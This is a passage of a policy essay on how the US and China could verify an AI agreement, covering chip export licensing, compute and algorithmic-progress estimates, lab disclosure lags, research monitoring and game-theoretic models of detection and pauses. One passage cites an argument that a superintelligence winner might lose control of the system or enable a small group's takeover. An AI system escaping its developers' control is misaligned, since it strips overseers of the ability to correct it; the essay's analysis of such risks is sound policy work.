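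ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served companies based in China, and none would say. It is also unclear whether Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts it, because data takes too long to travel. A reader replied that distance should not prevent training, and that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle. If the reader is right, about a third of the computing available to China could support training runs outside its borders.

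A new American rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, may give Washington a better view. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also applies if a data center starts serving such customers later. Data centers that already served them when the rule took effect have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

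The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need more than six months for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and analysts probably could not identify its building from satellite images. For rented computing, paperwork could therefore reveal much smaller clusters than images can.

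Exporters now also need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Many buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters have to report those transactions. The license applications and reports could give the US government a list of overseas data centers with American chips and show which ones serve Chinese companies.

The list will have gaps. The license requirement for rentals depends on what the exporter knows, so a Chinese company could avoid it by renting through a front that hides its parent. Customers could also split their work among data centers that each fall below the threshold, although the rule adds together sites that operate as a linked whole. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, presents it as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls (BIS 2026). If BIS refuses most licenses,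 some customers will probably turn to providers that don't apply for them, and Washington will know less about those customers than about licensed ones.

Licensed rentals would be unusually good shared evidence. The Chinese customer knows how much computing it rents and will probably learn that its provider needed a license. Beijing can get both facts from the customer, so it would know roughly what Washington had on file.

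### Which counts both sides share

Rivals come closest to a shared count on legal exports, because the seller reports its revenue and the buyer knows what arrived. Both sides can also make similar estimates of how much TSMC and the three large memory makers produce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a public database of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging the leading chip designers use. American holdings are also fairly open, because five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and all five publish accounts. As with construction, this openness makes Beijing's conclusions easier to predict than Washington's.

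Figures for China's domestic chip production, its smuggled chips and most of its rented computing remain private. Beijing can question the companies involved, while Washington has estimates with wide ranges and whatever its intelligence services add to them.

The private part of China's chip stock, which only China can count, is growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after tighter American controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales. Both governments could have counted a legally sold Nvidia chip, but the United States can't count the Huawei or smuggled chip that a Chinese company uses instead. Washington may think slowing China down is worth the lost information.

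Even a much more accurate count could leave out enough chips for a secret training run. By ChinaTalk's figures, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, excluding rented computing. A 1% error would be 18,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a week.

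## Which parts of AI progress stay hidden?

Even with a perfect count of China's chips, Washington would not know how good a model those chips could train. A model's quality also depends on training methods, which improve every year without changing anything that shows up in satellite images, power readings or customs records.

Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same AI capability with less computation. Researchers usually measure it by how fast training compute falls for a fixed level of capability. If a capability level takes 10²⁶ FLOP one year and a third of that the next, methods have improved threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a misnomer, because much of the gain probably comes from better training data rather than algorithms.

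### How fast do methods improve?

Nobody can observe the rate directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to productivity growth, which economists estimate as the part of output growth that labor and capital do not explain. In the simplest model,

*C* = *A* × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the methods. Analysts estimate *C* and *T* and attribute whatever is left over to *A*, so any error in either figure ends up there. Developers often keep *T* secret, and *C* comes from benchmarks, standard tests that some developers train their models to pass.

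Analysts have estimated algorithmic progress in several ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a capability level, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through those models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relies mainly on a statistical model but also compares individual AI models directly. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used data on 809 models to separate the progress that all developers share from each company's own advantage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that compare old and new methods in small training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes its range of estimates from a 2024 study.

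| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2× | |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | about 3.5× | |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | | 2–6× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6× | 2–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10× | 2–400× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
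| MIRI, median of its fitted lines | 16× | |
| MIRI, weighted average of its fitted lines | 60× | |

The annual figure for Mertens and colleagues is converted from a 7.5-fold gain over a little more than a year and a half. Dario Amodei, who can see one leading laboratory's data as the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

The estimates differ partly because there is little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model of similar ability and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that pair implies an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times, a year. The choice of average also matters: MIRI's 16× and 60× both come from the same lines.

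Many estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI cites an argument that this assumption could make one of its own estimates up to nine times too high. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some companies used up to 61 times as much compute as others to get the same performance. The compute needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold among major developers during the study period, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included.

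*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also found in experiments that some innovations save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Roughly a decade of progress improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for frontier models. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), gains that do not depend on scale were only about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023. On this view, much of the apparent progress in methods came from building larger clusters. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and frontier runs use at least a hundred million times as much compute.

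In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model design a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or less than 2-fold a year. They think data quality may matter less for large models. Their study also leaves out post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks. There is too little public data on post-training to estimate a trend.

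If most gains need large runs, a limit on compute would also slow the improvement of methods, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a reason to doubt this. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever more compute. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that suit small runs.

### The same model from a smaller run

Suppose the reference agreement sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and training methods become three times as efficient each year. A year later, a run of about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model as good as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP the year before. A state does not have to declare this run. The run needs no new chips, buildings or power lines, so nothing visible changes.

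Smaller training runs also need smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents takes about five months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how many H100-equivalents are needed to match the resulting model in the same time after methods improve.

| Years from now | Methods improve 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 3,300 | 1,000 |
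| 2 | 2,500 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 370 | 10 |

If the compute needed to match today's model falls 3× a year, within two years the site required would be too small for satellites to recognize reliably. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of this rate from 3× to 60× a year and warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

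Two governments can disagree about how capable a training run is because they are uncertain how fast methods improve. Suppose both know that China has carried out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If Washington thinks methods improve tenfold a year, it will conclude that the run was equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP with last year's methods, which matches last year's threshold. If Beijing thinks they improve threefold, it will conclude that the run was equivalent to less than a third of that threshold. The two governments would need to settle this disagreement before they could lower the limit to keep pace with better methods.

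The evidence on the most advanced models is more encouraging for monitoring. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier models' performance to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in their data. Better methods mostly reduced the compute needed to match what larger models had already achieved. A state trying to overtake its rival would therefore probably still need a large, visible cluster, although it could match last year's best model with much less compute. But the data end in March 2025, and laboratories have since reported faster progress.

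### What stays inside the laboratory

The news of faster progress came from figures that rivals cannot normally see. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Developers measure its errors on text it has not seen as loss or, in another form, perplexity, and lower is better for both. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's measurements for models going back to 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

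Outsiders had to wait about nine months for these figures, though they could test the models OpenAI released in the meantime. They still disagree about what the figures mean. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, that two years of ordinary research may have produced results all at once, just as OpenAI had spare compute to use. Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the data make it more likely that AI progress is accelerating. A monitoring agency in Beijing would have to choose between the same two readings, and Washington could not tell which one it had chosen.

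Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out post-training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in response to OpenAI's, and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. Loss figures from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the test data and on how each model splits text into tokens. OpenAI tested on a sample of its own code, which no rival has.

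OpenAI's graph includes an internal model that scored better than GPT-6.2, the company's latest release at the time. Rivals can see that the model exists, but they cannot test it or find out what OpenAI uses it for. Those uses matter because unreleased models can speed up the research that produces their successors. The evaluation organization METR studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

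From outside, a data center that runs AI systems doing research may look the same as one that answers customers' questions. Both produce heat, and neither has the regular rise and fall in power use of a large training run.

In early December 2026, the public learned of one capability of unreleased models only because governments and companies chose to announce it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) stated that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government promptly and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

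The US government therefore knew about this capability before the public did, and other governments cannot tell from the statement how long it had known. Counting chips or data centers would not have revealed the findings. A Chinese laboratory could have made similar findings without anyone outside China knowing, and a government that wanted to exploit them would have good reason to keep them secret.

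### DeepSeek in early 2025

The United States had already misjudged a rival's progress when much of the evidence was public. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, later said the company had told senior US officials before the release that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors (The Washington Times, 2025). DeepSeek caught up about five months after that briefing.

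OpenAI had estimated the size of its lead correctly. Mulligan said the surprise was that the first laboratory to catch up was Chinese, and called it a "jarring moment" for the company, its competitors and the US government.

DeepSeek had not worked in secret. In February 2024 it published the reinforcement-learning method it later used to train its reasoning model, R1. That November it let the public try an early version, R1-Lite, and reported scores close to those of OpenAI's o1-preview on some mathematics tests. In December it released its V3 model with a technical report and the weights, the numbers needed to run the model. It released the full R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

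Foreign analysts could read DeepSeek's papers but could not see how many chips it owned, which remains in dispute, or how much it had learned from American models. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks fast progress in methods, perhaps helped by distillation, makes DeepSeek's speed less mysterious.

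Some officials concluded that they should expect more surprises. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, said of Chinese developers in May 2025, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," and added that Americans should always assume this (The Washington Times, 2025). That assumption may be a sensible precaution for a country in a race, but it would not work for monitoring an agreement. If Washington suspects a hidden program no matter what it observes, China gains nothing by complying.

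### How late does public evidence arrive?

Papers, released models and outside tests still reveal a great deal. Mertens and colleagues could measure the field's shared progress from public data. Patel and Han could rebuild six years of improvements from published methods and data. Daley notes that analysts can also infer a laboratory's development schedule by combining its hiring and publications with power use and satellite images. Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them, and many important methods are simple enough to remember.

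Open-weight models are the closest thing to public evidence of AI capability. Washington and Beijing can download the same model and run the same tests, and each knows the other can. But the model shows only the minimum its developer can do, because the developer may have more capable models it hasn't released.

| Evidence | How late it came | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's loss figures | about nine months after the acceleration began | post-training and the test data |
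| METR's review of Anthropic | within weeks of the review | most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Methods known to the open-source community | perhaps several months behind the frontier | methods that laboratories have kept secret |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | a little over four months after OpenAI's preview | DeepSeek's total computing power |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | up to some months; exact dates withheld | the methods and the algorithms affected |

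*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* is the source of the estimate for open-source methods. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, a rival's methods would be 2.3 times as efficient as nine-month-old evidence suggested. If they become 10 times as efficient each year, the gap would be 5.6 times. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, a secret program with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up, so evidence as late as OpenAI's loss figures would arrive after it had done so.

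Companies also decide what to disclose. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. When Anthropic's models found weaknesses in cryptography that does protect the internet, the company withheld the methods. This was responsible, but it means rivals learn less about the most important discoveries than about the others.

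Even when outside reviewers get access to a company's internal evidence, they may be unable to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Foreign governments cannot check the redacted evidence, so they must either trust METR's judgment or do without it. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1× to 2.9×, depending on the analysis.

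### Could inspectors monitor research itself?

The reference agreement does not restrict research. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict some of it, because progress in methods could otherwise undo a limit on compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce such restrictions. The table gives some of the main ones.

| What an agreement might restrict | How inspectors could check | What they could miss |
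|---|---|---|
| New methods in large training runs | review the code of every run on monitored clusters | runs at secret sites |
| Research at declared laboratories | scan code automatically, station auditors, inspect records | work done elsewhere or disguised as something else |
| Research by AI systems | scan the prompts and outputs of models on monitored chips | disguised requests and unmonitored chips |
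| Small experiments at secret sites | rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | most sites that nobody reports |

Small experiments are the hardest to monitor. The paper cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity. The paper describes clusters of that size as "effectively undetectable". The smallest site in Parshall's study of electricity data was twice as large.

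Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually have to test its best ideas at scale, which takes more chips. If it used a monitored cluster, inspectors who reviewed the code might notice an unfamiliar method. The paper rates code review as especially valuable for that reason, although it would not help against a state with a large secret data center.

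The number of people to watch is also manageable for now. The paper estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, and speculates that a legal ban would cut their collective effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. The need for human experts will limit secret projects less as AI systems take over research, because a state can copy a model far more easily than it can recruit and hide a team. A secret project would then mainly need chips.

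These mechanisms differ in who learns the result. If American and Chinese inspectors jointly ran an automated review of a declared laboratory's code, both governments could receive the same finding without the laboratory having to show them the code. Such a finding could be almost public. For covert projects, whistleblowers and intelligence are likely to work best, according to the paper, but these usually inform only one side.

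### Accurate evidence that only one side has

Human sources can reveal things that sensors can't, such as the results of an internal test or the purpose of a new team. An agreement could encourage them to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modeled on an American program for reporting financial crime, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

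A government seldom knows what such sources have told its rival. In 2025 the security company Gladstone AI interviewed laboratory staff, intelligence officers and others, and reported that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If that is right, Beijing may know a lot about unreleased American models, but Washington cannot tell which ones or how much. Beijing could even have known about the cryptographic weaknesses before the companies announced them.

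This uncertainty can make even a perfect report useless for coordination. Suppose an engineer gives Washington documents proving that China has just completed a secret training run. Washington no longer has to wonder whether the alarm is false, as it did when errors were independent. But Beijing does not know about the engineer and thinks there is only a 30% chance that Washington has found out.

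Both states follow the one-period rule with the running example's payoffs and δ = 0.9. Each prefers to advance only if it is at least 72% sure that the other will. Beijing is only 30% sure, so it expects to have escaped notice and returns to restraint. If Washington can foresee this, it does better by also showing restraint (16.09) than by punishing (15.52), so it leaves a proven violation unanswered. Beijing can work this out too, so the risk of an informer no longer deters it.

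Washington could close the gap by telling Beijing what it has learned. More detail would make it easier for Beijing to find the engineer, since perhaps only a few dozen people knew about the run. A vague accusation would protect the engineer better, but Beijing might take it for a guess.

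## What kind of agreement could these signals support?

Secret proof of a violation does little to deter one, because the violator does not expect a response. An agreement works better if its consequences depend on evidence that both governments have. Negotiators can decide which activities to limit and how each side should respond to a suspected breach, but they cannot change what satellites or customs records show.

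### Limit what both sides can see

The reference agreement forbids undeclared training runs, which foreign agencies cannot distinguish from permitted work using satellites. Negotiators could instead forbid undeclared data centers above a certain size. Each state would share a list of its large sites, and any unlisted one would be a breach, whatever its chips were used for. Foreign agencies could check for breaches with images that the site's owner can also buy, and they would often know about a site more than a year before it opened.

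This rule is cruder than the original. It would catch some harmless data centers, and it would not stop a state from secretly training a model at a site on its list.

Rules about computation need the other side's cooperation. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify such rules today, but that five years of serious work could change this. Under their scheme, special-purpose verification hardware in data centers would send evidence to a separate data center that both sides had checked, which could analyze it without exposing secrets. An agreement could start with rules about buildings and add rules about training once this equipment existed.

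### Leave a gap around the limit

Suppose the governments worry about undeclared sites of 100 MW or more. By the earlier calculation, two separate agencies' readings match often enough for the one-period rule only for sites above about 1.6 or below 0.6 times the limit. To get matching readings on a 100 MW site, negotiators would have to set the limit at about 62 MW, and honest states would have to keep their undeclared sites below about 37 MW.

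The agreement could require states to declare every site above 37 MW but treat an undeclared site as a breach only if it looked larger than 62 MW. A cheating state could still build an 80 MW site and hope that the two sides would estimate its size differently, so the 62 MW limit has to be low enough that such a site would not matter much. An agency whose estimate fell at the limit would be unsure what its rival had concluded, but such estimates would be rare if honest states kept their undeclared sites well below the limit.

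Chip counts need a much wider gap. For two agencies to agree about a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the limit would have to be about 38,000, and honest states would have to keep their unrecorded chips below about 15,000. China might be unable to promise that, because its government may not know how many chips smugglers have brought in. A limit on large buildings would be much easier to keep and check.

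### Make responses short and start them together

In the running example, a bad reading has to lower a state's future payoff by at least 2.5 to cancel a gain of 1 from cheating. A smaller violation that gains the state 0.2 would require a loss of only 0.5, and a harsher response would waste part of the agreement's value on false alarms.

This is a reason to use graduated responses. Daley suggests steps such as tightening inspections or suspending reciprocal market access. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a range of suspicious conduct, from refusing a single inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data center. They think an agreement's survival may depend heavily on how well states handle the cases in between. But each extra step adds a boundary that the two sides may read differently, so a few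 clearly separate steps are safer than many small ones.

Responses should also expire. Suppose a bad reading led both states to advance for exactly two periods and then return to restraint, regardless of the evidence in the meantime. With public readings and δ = 0.9, this rule deters cheating and is worth about 1.71 per period, compared with 1.61 for the one-period rule and a ceiling of 1.75.

Private readings can put the two states out of step under this rule. If only Washington reads "bad", it starts its two periods of advancing alone. Beijing may then notice the American advance, start its own two periods, and still be advancing when Washington returns to restraint. Washington may notice that and begin again. During a long run of bad readings, they would never get back in step. This makes the rule separating in Mailath and Morris's sense, so it can fail no matter how closely the readings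 match.

Fixed review dates help because both sides start any response on the same day and use only the evidence since the last review. The one-period rule then applies, with the time between reviews as the period. Evidence from one interval has to affect the next and then lapse. If cooperation restarted at every review regardless of the latest evidence, cheating just before a review would go unpunished.

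The parties also need to settle in advance what happens if a review ends without agreement. Aarne and Petrie study AI chips with an added processor that enforces agreed rules, which lapse unless the parties renew them. If every chip shut down when the rules lapsed, one state could extract concessions by refusing to sign a renewal. Their remedies include an extension that only some of the parties need to approve and stricter rules that take effect automatically. They also suggest that a violator could regain trust after a small breach by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.

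### Will states tell each other what they have read?

Reviews would let the two governments compare evidence. They could most easily exchange data that neither side needs to hide, such as commercial images and the formula for turning fan counts into megawatts. Agencies that share both will usually reach the same verdict. Exchanging verdicts is harder because a state may have a reason to lie.

Suppose the two states respond jointly whenever either reports an alarm. Washington sees a "bad" signal and expects that Beijing has nothing to report. At δ = 0.9, telling the truth is worth 11.74 to Washington, because both states then start to advance, while reporting "good" is worth 16.09, because cooperation continues. Washington therefore reports "good", and if Beijing can foresee this, it has no reason to fear an alarm.

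*Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Compte, 1998) studies the problem that players avoid triggering a sanction that would also hurt them. A third player helps because the group may be able to detect cheating without a report from every player. For three or more players, Compte proved a folk theorem covering outcomes that everyone prefers to a breakdown of cooperation. There is no comparable theorem for two players, but they can almost always get close to an efficient outcome.

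Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, also proved folk theorems in which players voluntarily report what they have seen. Their main example is a cartel whose members suspect each other of secretly cutting prices, where each firm sees only its own sales figures. They make each player's future payoff independent of its own report, so it gains nothing by lying.

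A government gains nothing by lying or by telling the truth, so one that even slightly preferred to protect a source would stay silent. The theorem also requires that, for any two players, the evidence from the other players be enough to show whether one of the two cheated and which one. An agreement with only two members has no other players to supply that evidence.

*Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024) studies equilibria in which every player would lose at least some fixed amount by cheating or sending a misleading report. McLean and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these equilibria, provided that the players' combined reports can expose cheating and show who was responsible. For some outcomes, this must be possible without one particular player's reports. With two states, leaving out one state's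 reports leaves only the suspect's own, which the suspect can falsify. McLean and colleagues can relax this condition, but only by letting the penalty for lying shrink toward zero. An ally, a neutral state or a joint secretariat with its own evidence would therefore make honest reporting easier to sustain.

Two states can still check each other if their readings are correlated. In the earlier example, where errors are mostly shared, a state that has read "bad" is 90% sure that its rival has too. Let *K* be each state's loss when both report an alarm, and *D* its loss when their reports disagree. After a bad reading, a state expects to lose 0.9*K* + 0.1*D* if it tells the truth and 0.9*D* if it reports "good". Telling the truth is better if *D* is more than 1.125 times *K*.

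The penalty for disagreement therefore has to be somewhat larger than the penalty for an alarm both sides report, even though honest states would disagree in 2% of periods. Intrusive inspections on both sides might serve as the penalty for disagreement. If errors were independent, the expected penalty would be 0.1*K* + 0.9*D* for telling the truth and only 0.1*D* for lying, so no choice of penalties would make honesty the better option.

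Compte also found that players can reduce the losses from deterrence by waiting before they reveal what they have seen. Suppose the two states compare readings only every second period and respond only if both readings were bad. Honest states would trigger the response 1% of the time. A single violation raises that by 4 percentage points, to 5%, so the response must impose a loss of 25 to cancel a gain of 1. Honest states then lose 0.01 × 25, or 0.25, to false alarms every two periods instead of every period.

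The saving depends on patience. At δ = 0.9 the whole agreement is worth at most 20, so no response can impose a loss of 25. That would require a δ of about 0.94. The readings must also stay secret in the meantime, because a state that learned its first reading was good could cheat freely in the second period. Obara (2005), in *Folk Theorem with Communication*, extended Compte's technique to correlated readings, which AI monitoring would probably produce. But an AI agreement also needs early warning, so it can use only a short delay.

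Sugaya (2011) proved in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that patient players can generally cooperate without communicating, but two governments that could talk would have little reason to rely on the intricate strategies this requires.

None of these results deals with a source who would go to prison if a report gave away too much. One way to protect such a source is to use a secret tip only to decide where to look. If an engineer told Washington about an undeclared site, Washington could request an inspection there, and both sides would then have the inspectors' finding as evidence. Most requests should go to sites chosen at random, so that a request doesn't expose the engineer. If nine in ten did, Beijing would have little reason to suspect an informer after any particular request. This works for a site that inspectors can visit, but not for a stolen training result.

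### If the race ends suddenly

The theory assumes that the rivalry continues, so a state that cheats today can be punished later. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect one side to reach a decisive breakthrough, which may end the rivalry. If both states knew which period would be the last, neither could be punished for cheating in it. They would have no reason to show restraint in the period before it, and by the same reasoning cooperation would fail in every earlier period.

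An uncertain end is less damaging, because it only lowers δ. Suppose the race has a 30% chance of ending each year, and the governments are otherwise perfectly patient. With yearly reviews, δ is 0.7, just below the 0.714 the one-period rule requires in the running example. More frequent reviews raise δ because the race is less likely to end before the next one.

| Time between reviews | δ | Does the one-period rule work with 1% mismatches of each kind? |
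|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.70 | no, the threat is too weak |
| Six months | 0.84 | yes |
| Three months | 0.915 | yes |
| One month | 0.97 | no, states would rather not punish |

If the quality of the readings stayed the same, reviews could come anywhere from about six weeks to eleven months apart. But a shorter period gives each agency fewer images and reports. Suppose quarterly readings are less clear, so that the chance of a good reading is 0.8 if both states restrain, 0.6 if one advances and 0.5 if both do. The rule then requires 0.7δ to be greater than 1, which no δ can satisfy. Quarterly reviews would fail this test even with half the loss of clarity.

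Evidence may also arrive late, and at different times for each side. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, extended the folk theorem to such cases by having players wait before they respond. An AI agreement could do the same by reviewing each quarter's evidence one quarter later. Every response would then come two quarters after the conduct it punishes, which would lower the effective δ from 0.915 to about 0.84. The one-period rule still works at that level, but a lag of four quarters would bring the effective δ back to 0.7.

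These calculations treat the end of the race as a random event that neither side controls. The objection is stronger if cheating can end the race. Suppose that, with quarterly reviews and the original readings, a secret program has some chance each quarter of winning outright, and that winning is worth twice as much as the agreement. A chance of about 3% per quarter would then make cheating worthwhile, because the winner never faces the response.

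Repetition cannot solve that problem, but restraint may not need repetition if the race itself is dangerous enough. Aarne and Petrie analyze a contest that happens only once. Cooperation is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth *U*, and losing is worth 0, as is a catastrophe that ruins both. If *d* is the chance of such a catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first state to cheat wins, neither state gains by cheating as long as

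*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

With *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement holds if the first cheat's chance of winning, *w*, is below 74%. Faster detection helps by lowering *w* toward one half. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the limit falls to 56%, so monitoring has to leave the cheat with almost no head start. An agreement in a race that might end suddenly therefore depends more on finding a secret program before it can win than on punishing the cheat later.

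### A deadline that moves closer

Gan's model of a pause in AI development includes the cost of that kind of detection. A leading country proposes an amount of monitoring, *m*, measured in expected discoveries of a secret program per month. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each pays 27*m* in advance, then either pauses or secretly advances. If only one advances, the other may discover it within the response window, *w*, in time to restart its own program.

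Before the cost of monitoring, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A secret program that nobody discovers in time is worth 3.2 to the cheat and leaves the other country with 0.6. A country that discovers the program restarts, because 1.0 is better than 0.6. The cheat therefore gets 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and 3.2 if it doesn't. Pausing is at least as good as long as

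*e*^(−*mw*) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0.

So *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window needs more monitoring, but neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

The follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months, shrinks as chip stocks grow, and drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but its burden would outweigh the agreement's benefits. At month 24, each country's payoff would be 0.70, less than it would get from racing.

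| What changes in the model | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Chip stocks double every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | it cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research, verified | 25.5 |

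Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more reliable. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time or an earlier planned end to the pause. A limit on new chips would also help, because the growing stock of chips shortens the window.

At the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, 68% of secret programs would still succeed. To protect itself against a rival that misjudged the odds, a government would need much more monitoring.

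Every discovery in the model is true and public, so the model leaves out the main difficulty of private monitoring. Gan expects that false findings and private monitoring could make agreement harder, while repeated renewals could make it easier.

Greater danger does not always help the agreement hold. Gan also runs the model with the much higher risks of the scenario behind it, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, even after discovering a secret program. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

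### How good does verification have to be?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that verification that is far from perfect could still prevent a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that this race is not a prisoners' dilemma. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival might attack to stop the project. The winner might also lose control of the system, or a few people might use it to take over the state. They conclude that a well-informed government would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race.

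Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. In Katzke and Futerman's example, both sides get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state does better to cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is more than one in nine. Even poor monitoring could provide that much confidence. In a prisoners' dilemma played once, a state does better to race however confident it is that its rival will cooperate.

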